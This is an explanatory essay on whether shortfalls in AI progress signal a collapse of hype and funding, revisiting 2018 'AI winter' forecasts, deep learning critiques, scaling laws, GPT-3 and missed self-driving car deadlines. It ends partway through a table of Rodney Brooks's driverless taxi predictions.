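# Does the gap between expected and actual AI progress signal a collapse of hype and investment?

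## What a prediction of collapse claims

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply. The field has had two, which began at the end of the 1960s and the end of the 1980s. Between 2016 and 2018, several commentators forecast a third. They argued that AI had delivered less than its promoters had led the public and investors to expect, and that interest and funding would soon fall. People made the argument again in 2025, when much more money was at stake and the technology was advancing much faster.

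### AI in 2017 and 2018

Most of the excitement concerned deep learning, the dominant method in AI since about 2012. Engineers train a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple adjustable units, on large amounts of data until its outputs match the examples, rather than writing the rules by hand. The method's first great success was in image recognition. On ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million labelled photographs, the best systems mislabelled over 30% of pictures in 2010, under 5% in 2016 and 2.2% in 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019). People get about 5% wrong on the same test.

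Machine translation also improved. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) tracked a yearly competition in translating news, using scores that measure how closely a machine's translation overlaps with a human one. English-to-German scores were 3.5 times as high in 2018 as in 2008, but the comparison is rough because the organisers changed the test texts every year. The result that drew the most public attention was in the board game Go, where Google DeepMind's system AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, beat that system 100–0.

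Shoham and colleagues, who collected these milestones, warned that the tasks were highly specific and that success at them showed nothing about how well the systems would handle other tasks. Yoav Shoham said in Stanford News (2017) that computers still lacked "the common sense or the general intelligence of even a 5-year-old".

Business leaders were less careful. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, called AI the "ultimate breakthrough". Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, complained that Google's chief executive kept repeating the researcher Andrew Ng's slogan that AI is bigger than electricity. In 2018, Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* listed carmakers' target dates for autonomous cars: Elon Musk of Tesla had promised a fully autonomous car for that year, General Motors was aiming at 2019 and Ford at 2021.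 Investment also grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that worldwide investment in private AI companies rose from $589 million in 2012 to over $5 billion in 2016. Venture capital, which specialist funds invest in young companies in exchange for a share of them, grew 4.5-fold for American AI start-ups between 2013 and 2017, while venture funding as a whole roughly doubled.

This pattern could alarm anyone who knew the field's history. TechTalks' *What is the AI winter?* (2018) described the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs for solving problems in one narrow domain, which had also attracted companies with promises they failed to keep. Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of deep learning, blamed the earlier winters on people who "claimed things they couldn't deliver". Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher, wrote the most widely read forecast of a new winter. Piekniewski's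 follow-up that October, *AI winter* (2018), reported nearly a quarter of a million views for the essay and took its popularity as near-proof that something was wrong behind the hype, though that popularity is better evidence of how many people had doubts than of whether they were right.

### Four complaints under one word

Someone who calls AI overhyped may mean that the systems cannot do what their makers say, that hardly anyone uses them, that they earn too little, or that investors have paid too much. Each complaint requires different evidence, and rebutting one may not rebut the others.

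Capability is what systems can do, as measured by tests. The ImageNet error rate and AlphaGo's score against Lee Sedol are both measures of capability.

Use means how many people and organisations have adopted the systems, and for how much of their work. The best figure from 2018 comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reprinted by Shoham and colleagues, in which 2,135 people answered for their organisations. About half of the companies had built AI into at least one business process, but a firm with a single chatbot counted the same as one that had rebuilt its whole operation. Michael Chui of McKinsey added that most companies had not yet made the further changes needed to get much value from AI.

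Income is what the systems bring in through sales or savings. DeepMind shows why it should be considered separately from technical achievement. In 2017, the year of AlphaGo Zero, the laboratory lost its owner, Alphabet, about $580 million. Jeffrey Funk cited this loss as a warning in "What's Behind Technological Hype?" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2019). Meanwhile, online ad targeting and pricing and automated financial trading were less glamorous than Go but were two of the most profitable uses of AI, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

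Price is what investors pay for a claim on future income, whether they buy shares, back a start-up or, as large companies do, build data centres with their own cash. People can easily mistake price for a sign of achievement. Stanford HAI's *The 2018 AI Index Report* (2018) sorted its measures into "how much" and "how good", and put venture funding under "how much", next to conference attendance. Funding is a kind of activity, but it is also a bet on future income. The report's industry chapter covered investment, jobs, patents, adoption and how often executives mentioned AI on calls with shareholders, but it had no series for revenue. People debating AI progress in 2018 therefore had good data about capability, some data about price, and very little about the income that was supposed to connect the two.

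The four can also move at very different speeds. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives recent figures for three of them. AI systems had reached 94% by September 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of extremely hard mathematics problems. Yet people were using AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, was running at $100 billion a year by July 2026, but large effects on national output or employment had not appeared. As for price, technology shares stood at record highs in October 2026 while investors warned of a bubble (Rao, 2026, *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs*). Someone who looks only at the mathematics results and someone who looks only at the share of work tasks will have trouble agreeing on whether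 AI is overhyped, and neither can tell from that figure alone whether the shares are worth their price.

### Gap, bubble, plateau and winter

An expectation gap is the difference between what people expected AI to do by a given date and what it did. Measuring one requires a stated expectation and a date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares benchmark scores with forecasts that the research group collected in advance. The median forecaster expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the best system reached 40.7%, so there was almost no gap. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. A gap can therefore mean that AI exceeded expectations as well as that it fell short of them, which is what the critics of 2018 had in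 mind.

A plateau is a lasting slowdown in AI progress, measured only by what new things the systems can do. Progress that falls short of a forecast does not establish a plateau, because the shortfall depends as much on the forecast as on the technology. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Fifty years later, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe, AI was still well behind that prediction, but it was improving faster than it had in decades.

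A bubble exists when prices or investment are too high for the income the assets will bring, whether or not the technology works. Funk applies the economist Robert Shiller's account of how bubbles grow to AI and other technologies. In this account, rising prices look like evidence that prices will keep rising, newspapers and the financial industry supply reasons, and more people buy, which raises prices again. The same loop runs in reverse on the way down. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) includes the bust among British bicycle makers in the 1890s, which happened even though bicycles worked well. AI could likewise meet every technical forecast on time and still go through a bubble and a bust, if companies built more data centres than their customers would pay for, or if competition drove the price of AI services down towards cost.

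A plateau without a bubble is just as possible. If investors had paid only for what present systems earn, they would lose future growth and little else if progress stopped. Passenger aircraft are a rough parallel. Airliners no longer fly faster than sound, a disappointment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention, but airlines still buy them.

A winter is a loss of funding and interest, and it can occur independently of the other parts of the prediction. Nuclear fusion has fallen short of expectations for decades, yet by Funk's count the American government has put more than $30 billion into it. Funding can also disappear for reasons unrelated to performance. In 1969 Congress told the US military's research agency, then a main sponsor of AI, to fund only work with a direct bearing on military needs, and Popular Science counts that rule among the causes of the first winter. Exploratory AI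 research would have lost funding under the rule even if every result had pleased the sponsors. A burst bubble isn't necessarily a winter either, because shares can halve and recover within a couple of years while laboratories keep their budgets.

### The argument in steps

In *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?*, the data-mining researcher Fournier-Viger (2018) gave almost the simplest version of the prediction: some investors have huge expectations of AI, some of those expectations will go unmet in the short term, and this could lead to disappointment and then to less investment, "a winter". The argument has four steps when its assumptions are included.

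1. People expect more of AI than AI delivers.
2. Funding for AI rests on those expectations.
3. Investors and the public will soon notice the shortfall.
4. So funding will collapse.

The second step holds only if the expectations that AI disappoints are the same ones that people are paying for. In 2018, the evidence for a shortfall came largely from self-driving cars and from worries about how far deep learning could go, while a good part of the money came from companies that sold advertising, such as Google and Facebook. A company that pays for AI because it places advertisements better has no reason to stop when self-driving cars are late. *AI Winter Sets In* gives a similar reply to the winter forecasts, arguing that there was a great deal of hype but that AI was already generating significant revenue.

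In December 2016, the economist Robin Hanson published *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued against the idea that machine learning would remake the world economy within two decades, as in a well-known 2013 estimate that computers put about 47% of American jobs at risk. Although the title sounds unconditional, the last sentence says the boom must soon bust "to the extent" that it rests on hopes as grand as these, and Hanson did not try to measure that extent.

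The word "soon" in the third step raises a different problem. Piekniewski compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point but impossible to time. An investor who sold on a crash forecast ten years early would not feel that the forecast had been right. Piekniewski thought the signs of a winter were already in plain sight and that a strong narrative kept most people from seeing them. If so, people could keep missing them for a good while longer. The closest he came to a date was "perhaps sooner rather than later", so readers can't name a year by which the forecast would have failed.

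A shortfall that everybody notices can still fail to cause a collapse. In July 2025 headlines reported a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 95% of organisations that had invested in generative AI, which produces text and images, were getting "zero return". Technology shares plunged briefly, according to Sources' *No one knows how the AI bubble will pop*. Fifteen months later they were at the record highs that Rao describes, so the third step seemed to have happened without leading to the fourth. The episode is weak evidence, because the study was more nuanced than the headlines and investors may have decided that they had learned little from it.

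There are five positions on this argument, and they diverge at different steps. Piekniewski accepts every step. He bases the first on the claim that progress has stalled, so waiting would not close the gap. Hanson argues that the technology pays in only a few uses. He sees the shortfall as one of income, allows that a few large applications may be worth a great deal, and treats the second step as conditional.

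Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that AI's benefits are delayed. They accept that AI had barely affected the productivity statistics, but they object to the fourth step because investors act on expected future gains, which statistics about past output don't capture. Poor figures today are therefore compatible with sound investments, provided that the gains arrive once firms have reorganised around the technology.

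Todd rejects the first step. He thinks the expectations in forecasts made since early 2025 were too low. If he is right, there is no shortfall to discover, and the rest of the argument depends on one.

The remaining position is that the technology works but its investors will lose money. People who hold it can accept everything Todd says about capability and still expect a crash, because their argument does not depend on the first step. They ask whether technological gains will be "matched by economic returns", as the economics site EconoFact puts it, and they can point to history. Gildea found some 200 booms that required a large physical build-out. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts shares fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Warren and Gildea do not conclude that AI must go the same way. Past busts came after companies had built ahead of demand from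 paying customers, and they estimate that the AI industry has not done so yet.

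## The 2018 argument that deep learning had stalled

Piekniewski's forecast of a winter depended on the technical claim that deep learning had stopped improving in the ways that mattered. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the Google engineer François Chollet made related criticisms of deep learning in 2017 and 2018. Their criticisms were more specific, so they are easier to check against later results.

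### Piekniewski's case

The strongest part of Piekniewski's May 2018 essay concerns data. Deep learning had succeeded where engineers could get huge numbers of examples, either labelled by hand, as with photographs, or generated by a computer, as in Go, where a program can play against itself. Most real work offers neither source. He argued that more computing power would therefore help little unless the data also grew by an order of magnitude, and that in practice only simulated games could supply that much. If he was right, companies could spend more on chips every year and get less and less improvement.

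Piekniewski also cited signs of fading confidence. He thought leading researchers had gone quiet, and he counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and Baidu. They fell from 0.802 a day in 2016 to 0.668 in 2017 and 0.263 in 2018 up to late May. He thought new papers were incremental, whereas earlier ones had been revolutionary. In his view, DeepMind had produced nothing breathtaking since AlphaGo Zero, which used a vast amount of computing and could only play a game. Yann LeCun had stepped down as Facebook's head of research to become its chief AI scientist, and other prominent researchers were meeting officials in Canada and France. Piekniewski took this to mean that big companies were losing interest and that the researchers were looking for government grants.

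These early signs are weak, and Piekniewski himself called them "just the body language". A researcher who tweets less may be busy. Ng's 2018 figure is based on about 38 tweets, and he tweeted almost as little in 2015, 0.320 times a day, shortly before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

Critics replied that AI was already making money. Nine days after the essay, in *AI winter addendum* (2018), Piekniewski answered that present profits didn't matter. He argued that a winter would come if returns fell short of what investors had paid for, and that their largest bets were on self-driving cars. He also cited new papers on how easily image classifiers broke. In one, researchers made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and existing systems scored substantially lower on it even though the new pictures closely resembled the old. In others, a slight shift or rotation, or a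 change to a single pixel, could make a system mislabel a picture. These results are much better evidence than tweets, and they gave good reason to think that benchmark scores, including the falling error rates on ImageNet, overstated how well the systems could recognize images.

### One chart, two conclusions

Piekniewski's main evidence was a chart from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published twelve days before his essay. The chart showed how much computing power developers had used to train well-known AI systems since 2012, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. An early point on the chart is AlexNet, the neural network whose success on ImageNet in 2012 started the boom. Its makers trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards, which OpenAI converted to about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo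 Zero, in 2017, used more than 300,000 times as much. Over those years the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months.

OpenAI's staff thought this was a reason to prepare for much more capable systems, because more computing power seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas. They expected cost to end the trend eventually, but they saw plenty of room for spending to grow. The largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

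Piekniewski drew the opposite conclusion from the points for image recognition. VGG and ResNet, two successors of AlexNet, had used about 20 times its computing power by OpenAI's figures. Xception, a later Google network, had used around 860 times as much as AlexNet, but he judged it only slightly better than the others. He estimated that the gains saturated at roughly 100 times AlexNet's computing power. Engineers could now train AlexNet in minutes, he wrote, but apparently could not get qualitatively better results by training a network a thousand times larger. The other points high on the chart were for translation, which he thought was still poor, and games.

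The chart can't settle the disagreement because it records only the computing power developers used, so both sides had to find evidence of results elsewhere. Piekniewski used ImageNet, where much of the levelling off came from the test itself. A system that mislabels 2.2% of pictures can gain at most 2.2 percentage points, however much better it becomes at seeing. His reading also missed gains in efficiency. OpenAI's later analysis, *AI and efficiency*, found that a newer translation system had overtaken one from three years earlier using 61 times less computing power. A chart of the largest training runs doesn't show that kind of improvement.

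The newer translation system was the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017. OpenAI's 2018 article lists it in an appendix, among notable results that had needed little computing. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero took. Within two years, language models based on it did what Piekniewski had said could not be done.

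Some readers were cautious about the chart but did not believe that deep learning had stalled. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth astoundingly fast and examined what would follow if it continued. *On AI and Compute* attributes much of another commentator's pessimism to realising that the trend would soon have to stop. That worry is about money and hardware, and leaves open whether more computing would help if someone paid for it.

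### The October update and Chollet's remark

Piekniewski returned to his forecast in October 2018. He conceded that the hype was as strong as ever, with the field's main conference selling out in minutes, but he regarded hype as a lagging indicator. In the meantime, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had lost to human players after the organisers lifted most of the restrictions that favoured it. Rethink Robotics, one of the few companies he respected, had closed. As far as he knew, no AI system had solved Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game in which a player must take many actions before scoring any points.

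He also quoted a tweet by Chollet, whose software library Keras was a standard tool for building neural networks. Chollet wrote that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, and that progress, as he saw it, was "the slowest in 5 years". If so, each researcher was contributing far less than before, as one would expect if the field had used up its easy results. Chollet was giving his impression, without measurements, but he was well placed to judge. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), LeCun and two other founders of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had also agreed at a conference in October 2017 that research was no longer advancing rapidly.

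Part of the update went out of date almost at once. On 1 November Piekniewski added a note that OpenAI had solved Montezuma's Revenge, and in January he added another that a laboratory at Uber had done so too. A more important result had already come out that October, when *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported the best scores yet on eleven language tasks. Its system beat the previous best by 7.7 percentage points on GLUE, a combined test of language understanding. Piekniewski had written about cars, robots and games but not about language, the area in which deep learning was about to advance fastest.

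### Marcus's ten concerns

Marcus, then a professor at New York University, gave the most careful version of the technical argument in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018). His central claim was that a neural network, which learns a mapping from inputs to outputs, can interpolate between examples it has seen but does badly when it has to extrapolate beyond them.

He illustrated this with an experiment he had run in 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them, written in binary, but used only even numbers in the training. The networks handled other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd number, answering 14, for example, when given 15. Odd numbers end in 1 in binary, and every number in the training had ended in 0.

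Marcus listed ten concerns and thought many of them extensions of this problem. The main ones were:

- Deep learning needs too much data. If someone explains that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21, a person can say at once whether they have one. A network had no way of learning from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples.
- What it learns is shallow and doesn't transfer. DeepMind's programs played the Atari game Breakout superbly, but researchers at the company Vicarious found that a more advanced version failed when they moved the paddle to a different height.
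- It can't draw open-ended inferences from language. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added irrelevant sentences to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.
- It lacks background knowledge. Anyone can say whether a polyester shirt would make a good salad, and Marcus knew of nobody who had even tried to get deep learning to answer such questions.
- It does not distinguish cause from correlation. Children's height and vocabulary rise together, but a network that has learned the correlation has no means of representing that growing up causes both.
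- Nobody can see how it reaches its answers, which is a liability in fields such as medical diagnosis.
- Its answers can't be fully trusted. Researchers had made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle.

The other criticisms were that networks had no natural way to represent the nested structure of sentences, that they relied on the world staying stable, and that engineers found it hard to build dependable products with them.

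Marcus also warned about hype, and called another AI winter one of its biggest risks. Ng had written that AI could probably automate, "now or in the near future", any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Marcus thought this was plainly false and likely to leave executives disappointed. Facebook had launched an assistant called M in 2015, with much publicity, to help with almost anything, but had since limited it to a few jobs such as calendar entries. Marcus wrote that if driverless cars disappointed as well, the whole field could suffer a sharp downturn in popularity and funding. His forecast was more conditional than Piekniewski's. His greatest fear was that researchers would spend years refining one limited class of models and neglect riskier ideas that might lead further.

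Marcus wanted researchers to keep using deep learning but combine it with symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and variables, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. He called deep learning a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. He also wanted researchers to borrow more from the study of how children learn. The Next Web (2018) nonetheless reported that he thought the field should abandon deep learning and start over. Marcus was partly to blame, because the article reproduced his tweet from the previous September saying "we need to start over". He corrected this in December 2018 in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), writing that deep learning was a terrific tool for recognising things and that people had oversold it.

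Chollet had reached a similar position with a different argument. *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) described a neural network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations, like those that uncrumple a ball of paper. Most computer programs do not correspond to any smooth transformation, so he concluded that networks could not learn them. For example, he argued that a network trained on millions of product descriptions, each paired with the code engineers had written for it, still could not learn to turn a new description into working code. He said reasoning, long-term planning and the scientific method were also out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them". *The future of deep learning* (2017) proposed, much as Marcus later would, combining learned pattern recognition with program-like parts that handle logic and search.

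### The replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former head of the field's main professional association, answered Marcus within days in ten tweets. Synced reports that he objected that deep networks learn representations as well as mappings. A translation system, for example, reads a sentence, stores a representation of it and then produces a new sentence, and it did this better than any symbolic system had. LeCun agreed with Dietterich, said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero", and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which means training on examples that people have labelled. Reddit users complained that Marcus had ignored recent work on learning from very few examples. When the dispute resumed late in the year, Dietterich pointed out that nobody had proved any formal limit on what deep learning could do. Marcus accepted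 this but thought the practical evidence of limits was strong. Bengio partly agreed with Marcus, saying in an interview that researchers needed to extend deep learning to reasoning and causality.

LeCun's point about supervised learning turned out to matter most. A shortage of labelled examples limits supervised learning, but there were other ways to train a network. Marcus had considered learning without labels in his paper. He thought it useful but expected the main problems to remain. Systems would still need a lot of data, and he saw no advance towards open-ended inference or interpretability. This was among the clearest technical predictions in the 2018 debate, and evidence on it appeared within three years.

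### Learning from unlabelled text

A language model learns by predicting text. During training, the model receives the beginning of a passage from a book or web page and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this process billions of times. Because the text itself contains the right answers, nobody has to label the examples, and any writing can supply them.

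To predict text well, a model has to learn a lot besides spelling and grammar. Someone guessing the last word of a detective story needs to have followed the plot, and someone completing "the capital of Mongolia is" needs to know some geography. Devlin and colleagues trained their model on a related exercise, filling gaps in text using the words before and after each gap. For each of their eleven tasks, they then added a single layer to the trained network and adapted it with labelled examples. People still had to label data for each task, but the model had already learned a lot about language.

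Piekniewski had come close to this idea. His May essay proposed that a system should learn by predicting everything it perceives, since labels carry too little information to teach it much. He had video in mind and presented the proposal as a new paradigm to replace the existing one. Language models applied much the same principle to text using ordinary deep learning, and avoided the data shortage he had considered decisive.

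### The scaling laws of 2020

Piekniewski also claimed that making networks bigger had stopped helping. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) tested this for language by training many Transformers, the biggest about two million times the size of the smallest. It measured each model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a tenth would have a loss of 2.3.

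The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, they found

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

with similar formulas for the amount of training text and the amount of computing power. An exponent of 0.076 is small. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so each doubling removes about 5% of it. For computing power the exponent is 0.050, which means that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. Returns therefore diminish steeply, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still explains the laws to students in those terms.

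Piekniewski was right that a thousand times the computing power does not make a model a thousand times better, but wrong, at least for language, that the gains had run out. Kaplan and colleagues found that some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off at the upper end, although they knew the curve must flatten eventually. Their results were also relevant to his argument about data, because they estimated that the best use of ten times the computing power was a model five times larger trained on only twice as much text. Researchers at DeepMind concluded in 2022 that the amount of text should grow considerably more than that, but there was enough writing in the world to supply it.

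A lower loss is useful only if it makes models better at real tasks, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether it would. They thought that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in what models could do, just as steady economic growth hides the inventions behind it.

### What GPT-3 showed

OpenAI tested this with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type and nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet, well beyond the scale at which Piekniewski had thought better results unobtainable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a model of this size could do new tasks without further training. Earlier systems had needed thousands of labelled examples for each task. Brown and colleagues instead gave the model a text containing a description of the task and usually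 between 10 and 100 examples, and asked it to continue the text.

The results varied, but on some tests GPT-3 matched or beat systems that engineers had trained for those tests. It answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test when given only an instruction and 71.2% when also given some examples, the best result at the time for a system that could not look anything up. It could do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word in a sentence after being given its definition, a task much like Marcus's "schmister" example. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions and found that on most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size, and that larger models gained more from the examples.

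GPT-3 was still weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another and at some kinds of reading comprehension. Brown and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not tell whether it learned a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognised something similar from its training. In Marcus's terms, it may still have been interpolating between training examples so numerous and varied that few questions fell outside them. Marcus had considered adding more varied examples as a remedy in 2018, calling it data augmentation, but thought it would work better for pictures than for language.

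This hardly matters for the claim that deep learning had stalled. Piekniewski had said that larger networks would not do qualitatively better things, and GPT-3, a much larger network, did them with the same basic method he had dismissed. The scaling laws and GPT-3 show that in 2018 the gap between promise and performance could still narrow, but not that AI would meet its promoters' promises or that investors were paying a sensible price for it.

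### Marcus's concerns in 2026

Some of Marcus's objections have held up better than others. Models no longer need labelled examples of every task, so the schmister problem no longer applies in the form he gave it. But they now need even more data. *Headroom for AI development* estimates that a child encounters about one token of language a second, and so would need 31 years to encounter a billion. Outsiders guess that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about ten thousand times as much language as a person encounters. People do learn far more efficiently than these models, as Marcus said, but this did not hold the technology back as soon as he expected.

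His concerns about inference and background knowledge have held up worst. As late as December 2018 he wrote that deep learning had no obvious way of taking in basic facts, such as that dogs have noses, and recommended symbolic methods for building machines that learn by reading Wikipedia. GPT-3 later learned trivia from text, and the high FrontierMath scores of 2026 required long chains of reasoning. Chollet's claim about software has also held up badly, since turning a written description into working code is now one of the most common uses of language models. A later edition of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, adds language to its list of deep learning's surprising successes, though he still calls short-term expectations of the field somewhat overoptimistic.

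Marcus's objections about transparency and trust have held up much better. GPT-3 had thousands of times as many parameters as the networks he called black boxes, and they were no easier to interpret. Language models still state falsehoods with complete confidence, and users often can't tell from an answer whether it is true. In the 2024 article *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus reviewed one of his later critiques and marked most of its points "still true", including that machines were a long way from genuinely understanding language. Whether that point still holds depends on what counts as genuine understanding, and a score on a mathematics test won't persuade someone who thinks understanding is something else. His point about unreliable answers is easier to check, and anyone who uses these systems for work has to allow for it.

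It is harder to say who won the argument over causation and symbols. Models now answer many questions about cause and effect correctly, but they may be drawing on explanations that people have written down, which would not show that they can work out causes nobody has explained. The networks themselves lack the built-in machinery for rules and variables that Marcus wanted. However, developers now routinely let language models write and run ordinary programs while solving a problem, which is a form of symbol manipulation. Marcus can fairly call that a hybrid, though his opponents can reply that the network learned to write the program by predicting text.

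Piekniewski would probably not accept language as a test at all. He wrote in October 2018 that the only problem in AI really worth solving was Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people and animals find easy, such as seeing and moving about, are much harder for machines than chess or algebra. A model that writes good prose may still be useless at recognising a cyclist at dusk, and most of the money he expected investors to lose was in self-driving cars.

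## Self-driving cars as the test case

The 2018 critics relied heavily on self-driving cars as evidence because this was the one large AI project whose progress anyone could check. Carmakers had spent billions of dollars and named the years when their cars would be on the road. Piekniewski thought investors had made their largest AI bets in this field, and Marcus feared that delays could harm the rest of AI.

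Driving also tests the weakness both men saw in deep learning. A system that labels 98% of photographs correctly is excellent by the standards of ImageNet, but a car passes thousands of objects an hour, including some its makers never thought of. Engineers call these rare situations edge cases. Piekniewski pointed to slides from May 2018 in which Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, showed that some are hard even for a person to label. If neural networks failed outside their training examples, cars would be among the first products affected.

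### Three promises

In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it did not. Early in 2018 he was sure the drive would happen by that summer, but on 1 August, Piekniewski reported, he told investors it was no longer a priority and gave no new date. Tesla had meanwhile been selling "full self-driving" as an optional extra for cars that could not yet drive themselves. In October 2018 it took the option off its order page, saying that buyers found it confusing.

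General Motors (GM) announced in late 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in big cities from 2019. Cruise, a San Francisco start-up that GM had bought the year before, was responsible for the project. Cruise postponed the launch in July 2019 and first carried members of the public without a driver in early 2022.

In August 2016, Ford promised a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. It committed $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI to build the driving system, moved the date to 2022, and gave up in October of that year without launching the car.

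Most of the industry also missed its dates. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reproduced a chart of twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. Brooks defines "driverless" strictly, and under a looser definition a few might count as having come true late, but the dates were clearly wrong.

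### The evidence in 2018

Much of the debate relied on disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car under test. Companies testing in California had to report each year how far they had driven and how often the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. For 2017, Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, reported 63 disengagements in about 352,000 miles, or one every 5,600 miles. Cruise reported about one every 1,250 miles. Piekniewski cited the California data when he ranked Cruise second behind Waymo.

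These reports can show whether one company's cars need less help than they did a year earlier, if they drive on similar roads. They are a poor way to compare companies, because each firm chose its own routes and had some freedom in deciding which takeovers to report. A firm could improve its figure just by testing in a quiet suburb. The reports don't measure safety either, because a nervous test driver who takes over too early adds a disengagement, even though waiting too long may cause a crash. The distances were also far too short to compare death rates. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every death on the road, so 352,000 miles is too few to show that a machine is safer.

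Uber was testing in Arizona, which required no such reports. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left ample time to stop. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also restricted emergency braking to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and left emergencies to the human operator, who was looking at her phone.

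The board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, and Arizona for weak oversight. The software did fail on a case outside its designers' assumptions, much as Marcus would have predicted. But a more careful company would have tested for people crossing mid-block and kept a working emergency brake, so the crash is stronger evidence of Uber's failings than of the limits of neural networks.

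The reports about the two leaders, Waymo and Cruise, were more informative, although they came from anonymous insiders. Piekniewski quoted an investigation that found Waymo's cars around Phoenix had trouble merging onto freeways and turning left. A person familiar with the company said a car might go a whole day without help, but that "the edge cases are endless". Reuters had interviewed eight current and former employees and executives of General Motors and Cruise. One source at General Motors said "nothing is on schedule". The interviewees said Cruise's cars had difficulty telling whether objects were moving, and that a large launch in 2019 was highly unlikely.

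Reuters was right about 2019. Piekniewski went further and concluded that Waymo was nowhere near a serious launch. Two years later, in October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, though it took several more years to become a substantial business.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks made the most useful forecasts of the period, because he attached dates to them and has scored them publicly since. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He once ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he founded Rethink Robotics, whose closure Piekniewski had counted as a bad sign. Brooks (2018) argued in *My Dated Predictions* that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. For example, Brooks (2022) recalled in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022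 January 01* that the press and public had worried that truck drivers' jobs were about to disappear.

Brooks dates each predicted event as "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050, the year that begins just after his 95th birthday. The table gives his main predictions about driverless taxis, with his comments up to his July review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

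| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict or comment |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Had not really happened by 2024, because people were helping the cars remotely |
| Such services in 10 major US cities, using cars that people also drive themselves at other times | No earlier than 2025 | Unlikely before 2050 in this form |
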